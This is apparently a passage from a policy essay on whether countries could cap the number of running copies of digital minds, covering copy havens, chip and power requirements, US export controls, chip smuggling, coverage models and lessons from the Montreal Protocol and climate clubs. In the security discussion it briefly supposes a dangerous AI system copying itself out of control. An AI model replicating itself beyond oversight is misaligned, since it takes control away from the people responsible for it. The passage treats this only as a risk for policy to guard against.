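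- *Iceland.* In June 2010 the country's parliament voted for a plan to give journalists and their sources some of the strongest legal protection in the world. Grimmelmann contrasts Iceland with Sealand, since it has a police force, a public that supported the plan, and a parliament founded in 930. The vote only told the government to prepare the laws, and parliament has passed parts of the plan slowly, including a law to protect whistleblowers in 2020. Hosting companies there do advertise the country's respect for free speech to foreign customers.
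- *Bulletproof hosts.* These companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that they accused of supplying the LockBit ransomware gang, and Dutch police took 127 servers offline in Amsterdam. In July the United States did the same to Aeza Group of St Petersburg. In November it added a British company that it said Aeza was using to disguise its network and evade the sanctions.

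The bulletproof hosts are the hardest to reconcile with the view that a haven needs good law. Several did business for years in Russia, where they mainly needed the authorities to leave them alone. But a large state that tolerates a host may stop at any time, and the host will then have no more recourse than Lackey had. According to the US Treasury, Russian police had arrested two of Aeza's owners before the American sanctions, in a case about a drug market that used Aeza's servers.

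### Why a host of minds needs a dependable state

A ransomware gang that loses a server can rent another the same day, but a company hosting digital minds could lose much more. If each of the 10,000 accountants needed as much computation as a brain, their chips would cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, compared with the $220,000 Lackey said he had lost on HavenCo.

The more profit a host makes, the more risk it can accept. If each of the 10,000 accountants made $29 an hour in profit, they would earn back the price of the chips in about 45 days, so a reckless host might set up under a ruler who was likely to rob it within a few years. If competition cut the profit to $2 an hour, this would take about 21 months, and the host would care much more about the courts. If the minds were the size of a small language model, the chips would cost only about $500,000, and the host could afford to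 risk losing them almost anywhere. Lawless places are therefore more likely to attract small operations, and early ones set up before competition has reduced profits.

Someone who seizes the machines that run digital minds also gets the minds. When Lackey handed over control of HavenCo's servers, the family could run the business without him. A ruler who took over the servers running the accountants could similarly keep all 10,000 working for himself, or copy their files and sell the copies. The owner might not discover the copying, since his own files would still be there.

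HavenCo hoped eventually to keep customers' data encrypted even while its computers processed it, so that its own staff could not read it. Some AI chips now offer a version of this, which would make a mind file harder to steal but wouldn't stop a ruler from cutting off the power. It would also hide the minds from inspectors trying to count them or check how the host was treating them.

Interruptions matter more for minds than for websites. A gambling site can go offline for two months, lose customers and reopen, but a digital accountant whose machine stops without warning loses all her memories since her last backup, and she may never run again if the host goes bankrupt. HavenCo's plan to destroy a customer's machine during an attack and refund the fee would kill any mind without a copy elsewhere.

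These risks favour recognised, well-run countries over platforms at sea, which fits the finding that well-governed countries are more likely to become tax havens. A recognised country can also offer a host outside protection without giving up its own independence. Many countries have signed investment treaties, which let a foreign company seek compensation through arbitration if the government seizes its property. A host could use such a treaty without denying that the haven was a state, because only states can sign one. Antigua, a recognised country, was also able to take the United States to the World Trade Organization over online gambling, which Sealand could never have done.

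Such a treaty would entitle the owner to compensation for his chips and perhaps for his mind files. It would not protect the accountants unless the haven's own law let them go to court as persons, and a government that wanted to attract hosts might be slow to pass such a law.

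## Whether a haven could get the chips and power

A copy haven with honest judges and a reliable government would still need machines to run the copies on. Sealand had a few servers and its own generators, but a haven with a million digital minds might need more than half as much electricity as Iceland uses, and a million chips of a kind that almost all come from one manufacturer. Nobody knows how much computation a digital mind would take, so the haven might instead need very little power and very few chips.

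### Power for a million minds

The usual starting point is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Estimates based on how neurons work ran from about 10^13 to 10^17. These figures are for matching the brain's abilities, and emulating a particular brain in detail might take far more.

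An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. It uses up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. If each mind needed one chip to run at human speed, a million minds would draw about 1.4 gigawatts.

Iceland uses more electricity per person than any other country, and its total use averages about 2.3 gigawatts. The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, put at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. At the H100's efficiency, that is enough power for about 680,000 such minds. Newer chips do more with each watt, so a haven that could buy the latest ones could probably run more minds on the same power.

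The answer depends heavily on the size of the mind. The first row of the table uses Shiller's small language model, and the prices are from 2025.

| Operations a second per mind | H100s for a million minds | Cost of the chips | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.3 × 10^12 | 1,300 | $42 million | 1.9 megawatts | Under 0.1% of Iceland's use |
| 10^13 | 10,000 | $310 million | 14 megawatts | 0.6% of Iceland's use |
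| 10^15 | 1 million | $31 billion | 1.4 gigawatts | 60% of Iceland's use |
| 10^17 | 100 million | $3.1 trillion | 140 gigawatts | More than Japan uses |

No country could currently meet the requirements in the last row. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the whole world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. But almost any country could supply 14 megawatts.

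The earlier example of a small country collecting $876 million a year by licensing ten million instances now looks less plausible. If each mind needed as much computation as a brain, the country would need 14 gigawatts, six times what Iceland uses, and its hosts would need to buy $310 billion of chips. If the minds were the size of a small language model, 19 megawatts would be enough.

A haven needs enough electricity, but the electricity doesn't need to be cheap. An H100 that cost $31,000 and lasts five years costs about 71 cents for each hour it runs. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 14 cents, for a total of about 85 cents. That leaves about 15 cents of the $1 an hour assumed in the earlier examples for the building and staff. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 14 cents to the cost of an hour's work that sells for $30.

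However, new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Iceland could free up more than a gigawatt by closing its aluminium smelters, but few small countries have an industry that uses that much power. A haven for brain-sized minds would also be easy to spot, because a site that turns a gigawatt of electricity into heat needs rows of cooling equipment that show up in satellite pictures.

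### Which countries have the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries have the remaining 18%. If those shares apply to Stanford HAI's world total, these other countries together have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s.

Epoch AI had earlier found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, and China 15%. Epoch based the newer figures on customs records and domestic production instead, so the difference doesn't prove that China's share has fallen. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but the number of buildings is a poor guide to how many minds they could run.

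American companies own a similarly large share. Epoch AI estimates from data on who bought the chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Some of their machines are abroad, but all five companies would suffer badly if they broke American law, as UBS would have if it had kept its secret accounts. A coalition that included the United States could therefore control most of the world's AI computing through a handful of companies. Without the United States, the coalition would have at most 28% of the world's AI computing capacity inside its borders and little power over the owners of the rest.

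### The companies behind the chips

Nvidia chips supply more than 60% of AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon designed many of the others. These companies don't manufacture their own chips. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs: advanced silicon wafers, packaging and high-speed memory. TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits.

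China's efforts suggest that a haven would find it hard to make its own chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, another Epoch article, says the software for Chinese chips is buggy and badly documented. A small country would have none of China's engineers or factories. It might buy chips from Huawei, but Chinese companies want them too.

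A haven would also have to compete for scarce chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that chip production now limits how fast companies can build AI data centres, and that new factories take years to build. It concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage over buyers. If the haven whose output doubled every month started with 1% of the world's AI chips, and each mind's needs stayed the same, within seven months it would need more chips than now exist.

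But a shortage could also work in the haven's favour. Because the cap forbids extra copies, a chip inside the coalition might have to do less profitable work. A host in the haven could earn $29 an hour by running a copy on the same chip, so it could afford to pay far more for the chip than buyers inside the coalition.

### American export controls since 2022

The United States already tries to keep advanced chips out of certain countries, mainly China, to slow military and AI development there. These controls are the closest thing to a test of whether a few governments can decide who gets computing power, though they were not designed to limit copying.

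US rules on chip exports have changed repeatedly. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded by designing slightly slower chips for Chinese customers. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too and extended the licensing requirement to many more countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through them.

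In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the US Commerce Department published the rule that became known as the diffusion rule. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, along with controls on the weights of closed AI models (models whose owners have not published them). Close allies could buy chips freely, but most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 each through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. This was the nearest any government has come to limiting how many digital minds other countries could run. With 50,000 H100s, a country could run 50,000 minds at the brain-sized benchmark or about 37 million at the small-model benchmark, so the limit might be very strict or have almost no effect.

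In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed the rule in November 2026, which also removed the controls on model weights. American export rules now regulate the machines that could run a digital mind much more tightly than the mind file.

Sales to China became easier, too. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, a seller may ship to China at most half as many of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely.

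According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), by late 2026 exporters needed an American licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and some 20 other places, wherever those companies operated. Companies based in the other 150 or so countries, including Iceland, can import advanced chips without a licence as long as they don't rent too many of them to the restricted companies. In most of the world, a government that wanted to become a copy haven today would face a long wait for chips but no legal obstacle to buying them.

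The controls have shown that one government can reach far into the chip trade, but may not do so for long. The diffusion rule lasted less than two years on paper and was never applied. A cap on copies would need the countries that govern the chip suppliers to keep the same policy through several elections and resist exporters who want the sales.

### Chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. Documented cases alone account for nearly 300,000. A separate Epoch analysis finds trade records consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips passing through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

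Earlier figures were lower and even less certain. CNAS (2025) found Chinese sellers advertising what seemed to be around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The median estimate is about 4% of the world's capacity, and a determined haven would need much less. With 660,000 H100s, a haven could run 660,000 brain-sized minds or nearly 500 million small ones. Paying smugglers twice the normal price would add only about 70 cents to the cost of each hour of a chip's use, so high prices alone would not stop the haven's hosts.

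The controls probably did leave China with fewer chips. Chinese AI companies use Huawei's chips and rent Nvidia's abroad, which they would have less reason to do if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. But it is hard to say how much of the gap with the United States comes from the controls. Epoch also reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

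### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import chips can rent them in a country that can, and use them over the network. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, supplies Chinese firms in this way from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the American government has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia.

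The accounting firm in the earlier example would use a copy haven in much the same way, except that the Chinese customer's government does not object.

For four years American controls mostly applied to chips as goods and left this kind of service alone. That changed on 19 November 2026, when a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works:

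- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Renting through a middleman counts.
- The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
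- Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the exporter has to settle the matter before it ships anything.
- The rule reaches chips that are already installed. A data centre that begins renting to the restricted companies needs permission, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

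A coalition with a copy cap could adapt most of this by refusing chips to any data centre that ran more instances for coalition firms than their quotas allowed. It would not have to send anyone into the haven. The threat would be strong as long as hosts needed new chips every few years. But the American rule depends on who the customer is, which a host usually knows from its contracts. It would be harder to find out what the customer was computing, as a copy cap would require.

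The threshold is also much too high to limit small minds. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, which takes thousands of chips at once. A host with 750 H100s could run 750 brain-sized minds or about 560,000 minds the size of a small language model, and those 560,000 would be more than enough to replace a medium-sized country's accountants.

The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. Legal 500's open questions include how the Bureau will decide on licences and what happens to a data centre that applies but doesn't get one within the 90 days. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so at least one host country seems to prefer cooperating to losing access.

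Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control who uses American chips through the cloud, as it controls who buys them. The House of Representatives has passed it, but the Senate had not when NDTV Profit reported on it. Nvidia nonetheless told customers that it would stop selling to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Under that policy, a data centre with 20,000 chips could rent 10,000 to Chinese firms, well over the limit at which the new rule requires a licence.

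A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a customer of misusing their chips. Hosts of digital minds might need similar legal protection to report a customer who seemed to be running too many copies.

### What the Gulf states gave for their chips

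Some countries try to attract data centres, and the Gulf states have the most to offer. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, notes that they draw developers with energy and capital. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes large projects by state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A rich government with plenty of gas could easily power a million brain-sized minds, but it would still depend on others for the chips.

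The UAE got advanced chips on unusually good terms. In July 2026 the United States began letting the Emirati government and approved companies import them without a licence. The reasons given in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) include the country's military partnership with the United States, its help in a recent American operation, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the American economy.

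In return, the UAE has accepted several conditions. It reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, as Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports. It polices the trade in sensitive goods, and an American export control officer works in the country. Eight of the approved companies are American: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Approval for the other two, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, lasts 270 days. They must then become "U.S. companies" or apply again, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, though the Bureau will normally grant one.

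These terms would make it hard for the UAE to become a copy haven against American wishes. Most of the approved buyers are subject to American law, and the others could lose their supply of chips within a year. If the United States belonged to the coalition, it could add a condition limiting the number of running instances, and the Emirati government would have a lot to lose by refusing.

The same arrangement could protect a haven if the United States didn't care about copying, or cared more about something else. The UAE won its privileges partly through military cooperation, which has nothing to do with how carefully it would supervise digital minds. A government that wanted an airbase or a large investment might overlook an ally's 10 million unlicensed digital accountants.

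War is another risk for hosts in the region. Epoch judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail AI data centre construction worldwide, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. An owner could send copies of his mind files out of a war zone over the network, but he would have to leave the chips behind.

### Old chips and cheaper minds

The two best reasons to think that a coalition could limit copying through hardware are that a chip can be in only one place at a time and that it eventually fails. A haven that lost its suppliers would keep the chips it had, but some would fail each year and it could not replace them. This gives a coalition a kind of pressure that it lacks over bank accounts or mind files.

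But a haven could run more minds on the same chips if each mind came to need less computation. Suppose it has N chips, each running one mind, when the coalition cuts off its supply. A fraction w of the chips fail each year, and the computation that a mind needs falls by a factor of e each year. After t years, the number of minds it can run is:

N × ((1 − w) × e)^t

If a haven starts with 100,000 chips that can each run one mind, and a tenth of its working chips fail each year without being replaced, it will have about 59,000 chips after five years. If the computation each mind needs stays the same, the haven can then run about 59,000 minds. If that computation halves every year, it can run about 1.9 million. The number of minds each chip can run needs to grow by only 11% a year to make up for the failures.

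Costs have been falling quickly for present AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew only 2.6 times, because newer hardware has better memory and faster connections between chips. A haven under embargo would miss those gains because they require new hardware, but it would still benefit from better software and smaller models. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. These results don't show that the smaller model can do the same work, and progress may not continue at this rate.

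Hosts could also make such savings more easily with some minds than with others. A host that only wants tax returns done can replace its digital accountants with smaller ones that do the job as well. An emulation like Ines would no longer be the same person if a smaller model replaced her, though engineers might find ways to run the same brain with fewer operations. An embargo could therefore work better against a haven full of emulations than against one that mass-produced digital workers of a new design.

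Published models weaken the limit further. Anyone can download OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, so a haven wouldn't need to steal it or persuade an owner to send it. Its 32 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which fits on one good gaming card. There is no good evidence that a model like this has experiences. But if somebody published a digital mind of that size, a coalition that controlled every advanced data-centre chip would still have to worry about the hundreds of millions of gaming computers that people already own.

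## How much of the world a cap must cover

No coalition is likely to control every chip or persuade every government, so anyone who designs a copy cap has to decide how much copying beyond its reach they can tolerate. Two simple models of coverage, the share of the world's capacity to run digital minds that is under the coalition's rules, show how the answer depends on a few numbers. The numbers are invented, so the models illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

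### When the hardware stays put

Suppose the world's computers could run M instances at once if they did nothing else, and the coalition wants the world total to stay at or below N. It licenses L instances inside its own countries and covers a share s of the world's capacity. Hosts elsewhere devote a share u of their capacity to digital minds and use the rest for other computing. The cap holds if:

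L + (1 − s)uM ≤ N

The coalition therefore needs to cover at least this share:

1 − (N − L) ÷ (uM)

Let M be 100 million, N 10 million and u one half. If the coalition licenses 9 million instances, only 1 million may run elsewhere, and it must cover 98% of the world's capacity to keep outsiders to that number. If it licenses 5 million, 90% is enough. The table shows the coverage it needs for other values of u.

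| Licensed inside the coalition | Outsiders use 10% of their capacity | Outsiders use 50% | Outsiders use all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 million | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| None | 0% | 80% | 90% |

A coalition needs less coverage if it issues fewer licences, but its members then have to accept running fewer instances. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity. If they formed a coalition, hosts elsewhere would run 9 million instances in this model, and the two countries would have to share the remaining 1 million under the cap. A coalition of every country except the United States would cover 28% of that capacity, and American hosts alone would run 36 million instances.

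The least certain number is u. Shiller thinks that people's interest in digital minds and comfort with them will probably limit the numbers more than computing does. The model assumes that outsiders' copying depends on their hardware, which makes less sense as each mind needs less computation. If engineers cut that computation to a hundredth, M would rise to 10 billion, and a coalition with 98% coverage would leave outsiders able to run 200 million instances. They might run far fewer if demand were low, but a shortage of chips would no longer limit them. To be certain that outsiders couldn't run more than 1 million, the coalition would have to cover 99.99%.

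### When the copying can move

A firm that can't get a licence at home can rent machines abroad, and a haven can buy more chips to serve it. The second model therefore starts from demand. Suppose that without a cap the coalition's hosts would run 50 million instances and nobody would run any elsewhere. The coalition licenses 9 million and so displaces 41 million. Some of the firms affected hire people, use ordinary software or give up the work, while others send their mind files to a haven. If 10% of the displaced instances reappear there, the haven runs 4.1 million. The world total is then 13.1 million, 31% over the limit of 10 million.

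In general, if D is the demand and k is the leakage, the world total is:

L + k(D − L)

| Leakage | Coalition licenses 9 million | Coalition licenses 5 million | Coalition licenses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 million | 5.9 million | 1 million |
| 10% | 13.1 million | 9.5 million | 5 million |
| 25% | 19.3 million | 16.3 million | 12.5 million |
| 50% | 29.5 million | 27.5 million | 25 million |

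A coalition that licenses 9 million copies can tolerate leakage of only about 2.4%. If leakage is 10%, it has to cut its licences to about 5.5 million to keep the world within the limit. Cutting licences works as long as leakage is below 100%, because each licence withdrawn removes more copies at home than it adds abroad. Above 100%, a stricter cap increases the number of copies in the world.

Climate policy is the best-studied comparison. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) explains that if only some countries cut their emissions, carbon-intensive industries shift to the others, whose emissions rise. Economists' models usually put this carbon leakage well below half of the emissions cut, although a few models in which heavy industry relocates easily put it above 100%. Copies would probably leak more than carbon until the havens ran short of chips, because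 an accounting firm only has to send a file to run its copies abroad, while a steel company has to build a new mill and ship the steel back.

### Different purposes, different coverage

A country can protect its elections and its welfare budget without any partners, because it need not give votes or benefits to copies in a haven. If some of those copies later moved to the country and applied for citizenship, it could use the limits that Bostrom and Shulman suggest for illegally mass-replicated copies, which would also reduce the incentive to make them. But the copies would be legal in the haven where they were made, so the country would have to define illegal copying by its own cap.

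Countries that share power by population would need a common rule. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions require the support of governments representing at least 65% of the Union's people. If one member let its hosts run 100 million instances and the Union counted them as residents, it would have more voting weight than Germany.

Haven copies could also influence elections without voting. Shiller points out that people's regular conversations shape their beliefs, so digital minds might give their makers a good deal of social control. Keeping the copies off a country's electoral roll would not stop a haven's virtual friends from talking to its voters every evening.

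To protect wages, a country needs a barrier against work from havens. A country that could keep cheap tax returns off its market would protect its accountants there even if no other country had a cap. But if its accountants earn a fifth of their income from foreign clients, the barrier can't protect that fifth. Each additional country that adopts both the cap and the barrier protects a little more of it. The country's other exporters also have a reason to want more countries to adopt them, because a manufacturer that has to pay $30 an hour for accounting competes with foreign manufacturers that pay $2.

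When the purpose is to prevent bad lives, each new member usually helps, because a cap in one more country leaves fewer minds that somebody could mistreat. But the gain depends on where the displaced instances go. Suppose a country hosts 1 million instances, of which 5%, or 50,000, have bad lives. It joins the coalition and cuts the number to 200,000, of which 10,000 have bad lives. Of the 800,000 displaced instances, 10% reappear in a haven without inspectors, where 60%, or 48,000, have bad lives. The total with bad lives rises from 50,000 to 58,000, even though the world has far fewer copies. If only 30% of the instances in the haven had bad lives, the total would fall to 34,000.

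Security needs the widest coverage, though partial coverage still helps. Suppose 100 countries are outside the coalition, and each has a 1% chance a year of letting a dangerous AI system copy itself out of control. If the risks are independent, the chance that it happens somewhere in a given year is 63%. Bringing in 90 of the countries cuts the chance to about 10%, and bringing in 99 cuts it to 1%. A government that finds a 10% annual risk unacceptable would need nearly every country to join.

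The requirement is even stricter when measured in chips. A thousand H100s make up about 0.006% of the world's AI computing capacity and could run a thousand brain-sized minds. A coalition that covered 99.99% of that capacity would still leave out the equivalent of more than a thousand H100s. Covering every country would not be quite enough either, because the cap would also need to cover space. Bostrom and Shulman think governments should supplement the Outer Space Treaty, partly to reduce the risk of unsafe AI development by those competing for resources there.

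### How the Montreal Protocol reached everyone

Governments have occasionally brought the whole world under a rule that cost some industries money. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries took part in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified the treaty.

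The treaty protected the first countries to ratify it from having to act alone. Under *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme, it would take effect in January 1989 only if it had at least eleven ratifications by then, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Otherwise it would take effect after those conditions were met.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. UNEP's *Article 4* set out several measures in the original text:

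- Members had to ban imports of the chemicals themselves from non-members. The amended text of UNEP's article gives 1 January 1990 as the starting date for the first group of chemicals.
- They were to draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals and ban imports of those as well, although a member could object to the list.
- They had to consider whether to ban products that non-members had made with the chemicals but that no longer contained any.
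- They had to discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies or credit for exporting equipment that would help non-members make them.
- They could exempt a non-member that obeyed the limits and reported its data.

A copy cap could have similar rules. It could treat mind files like the chemicals, a robot or a virtual friend like a refrigerator that contains them, and tax returns prepared by copies like products made with the chemicals but containing none. Barrett reports that experts judged a ban on products of this last kind unworkable, so members never adopted one. The treaty worked without that ban, but a cap meant to protect accountants' wages would depend on a similar one.

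Barrett gives several other reasons for the treaty's success. It limited each country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production, so a member gained nothing by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead. Developing countries got easier limits at first but had to meet the same final limits as rich countries. Rich countries paid developing countries' costs through a special fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough.

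As more countries joined, the market open to non-members shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which countries had little choice but to join. India, which had been planning to make and use more CFCs, at first resisted. Brack, in a chapter on the trade rules, writes that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim of the rules had mattered more, getting as many countries as possible to join or stopping manufacturers from moving to non-members and selling back to members.

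The treaty also had advantages that a copy cap might lack. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Barrett adds that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed.

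Digital minds might also have a substitute, the mindless software that Shiller thinks firms may use for office work anyway. AI companies that could sell such software might accept a cap as readily as the chemical companies accepted theirs. Switching to this software would be compatible with a cap meant to prevent bad lives or protect elections, but accountants would still lose their jobs.

### The point at which joining pays

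We can work out the tipping point in a simple case. Suppose the world has 101 countries of equal size, and each gains $10 million a year from trade with each of the others. Coalition members refuse all trade with nonmembers. A country that joins also loses $400 million a year because its hosts can run fewer copies.

If z of the other 100 countries have joined, staying out costs a country 10z million dollars in lost trade. Joining costs it 10(100 − z) million in trade with the outsiders, plus the $400 million. It gains by joining if:

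10z > 10(100 − z) + 400

In this example, when more than 70 other countries are in the coalition, every country still outside gains by joining, and the coalition grows until it includes everyone. With fewer than 70 others inside, each member gains by leaving, and the coalition falls apart. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory of environmental treaties to vaccines, calls a coalition internally stable when no member has a reason to leave. The only stable outcomes here are that everybody joins or nobody does.

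Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that tying trade to a problem such as climate change creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Montreal's entry-into-force rule helps with these expectations. If a copy treaty took effect only after 71 countries had ratified it, a country could ratify early without losing any trade or copies until then.

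Countries that profit more from copying are harder to bring in. The small country in the earlier example, which earns $876 million a year in fees from hosts, would join only after 94 of the other 100 had. If a fund like Montreal's paid it $400 million a year, it would join after 74 had. A country that made more than $1 billion a year from copies would stay out even if every other country had joined, because its trade is worth only $1 billion a year.

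This example is harsher than the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade only in the chemicals and related products. Other governments must believe the coalition's threat, and Barrett warns that more severe punishments are usually less credible. He thinks countries believed Montreal's threat because a trade ban also kept production from moving to non-members, which gave members their own reason to impose it. Members of a copy coalition might have no such reason. In the earlier example, a country that banned cheap accounting from a haven would give up $8 million overall.

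Countries that join may still break the rules, and in the first model only hosts that face the cap count towards coverage. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, yet Barrett reports that its emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target. Under Kyoto, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on a looser one and avoid the extra cuts. A copy treaty with a similar penalty would let a member run a million extra instances and then bargain for a bigger quota.

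Penalties taken from money held in advance would be harder to escape. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that a treaty pay refunds to encourage members to join, stay and comply. A copy coalition could require each member to leave a deposit that earned 5% a year, and pay out the interest only if inspectors found that the member had enforced the cap. A country that could make $100 million a year by ignoring excess copies would then need more than $2 billion on deposit to earn more by enforcing the cap, and few small countries could afford that.

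### Climate clubs and Europe's carbon charge

The economist William Nordhaus suggested a milder penalty than a trade ban. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small, uniform tariff on everything they imported from non-members. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, describes the idea as trade benefits that members give each other and deny to outsiders until they adopt climate-friendly policies. A uniform tariff is easy to run because customs officers don't need to know how the goods were made. Nordhaus's modelling suggested that small tariffs could hold a large club together when the carbon price was modest, but that a high carbon price made membership too costly for many countries.

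A copy cap is closer to the second case. Suppose the small haven sells $2 billion of ordinary goods a year to the coalition. A 3% tariff would cost it at most about $60 million, far less than its $876 million in fees. The tariff would have to reach about 44% to match the fees. A country with few hosts and large exports would be much easier to persuade. A club with a fairly low tariff might therefore enrol most of the world and still fail to attract the countries that were running the copies.

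The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest working example of a barrier based on how producers make goods. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement and some other goods have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emitted making them, less any carbon price paid in the country of origin. Importers start buying certificates in 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. European producers still receive many of their emission permits free, so the charge is lower for now to match. Nobody can yet tell how much leakage it prevents.

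Barrett foresaw the main difficulty, which is that two identical products from one country can have very different emissions, depending for example on how the factory got its electricity. The EU asks producers for verified figures and applies default values when they have none. A copy coalition could do the same with work from abroad. If a foreign firm wouldn't let inspectors see who had prepared its tax returns, the coalition could assume that each return took a copy one hour and charge the $20 levy from the earlier example. A firm with human accountants would then have a reason to let the inspectors in, while a firm using copies could pay the levy and still make a profit.

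Border charges also remove outsiders' advantage only in the members' own markets, so a haven would pay no charge on sales to customers outside the coalition. Barrett notes that countries outside a treaty can still benefit from it without sharing the cost.

### Closing havens one at a time

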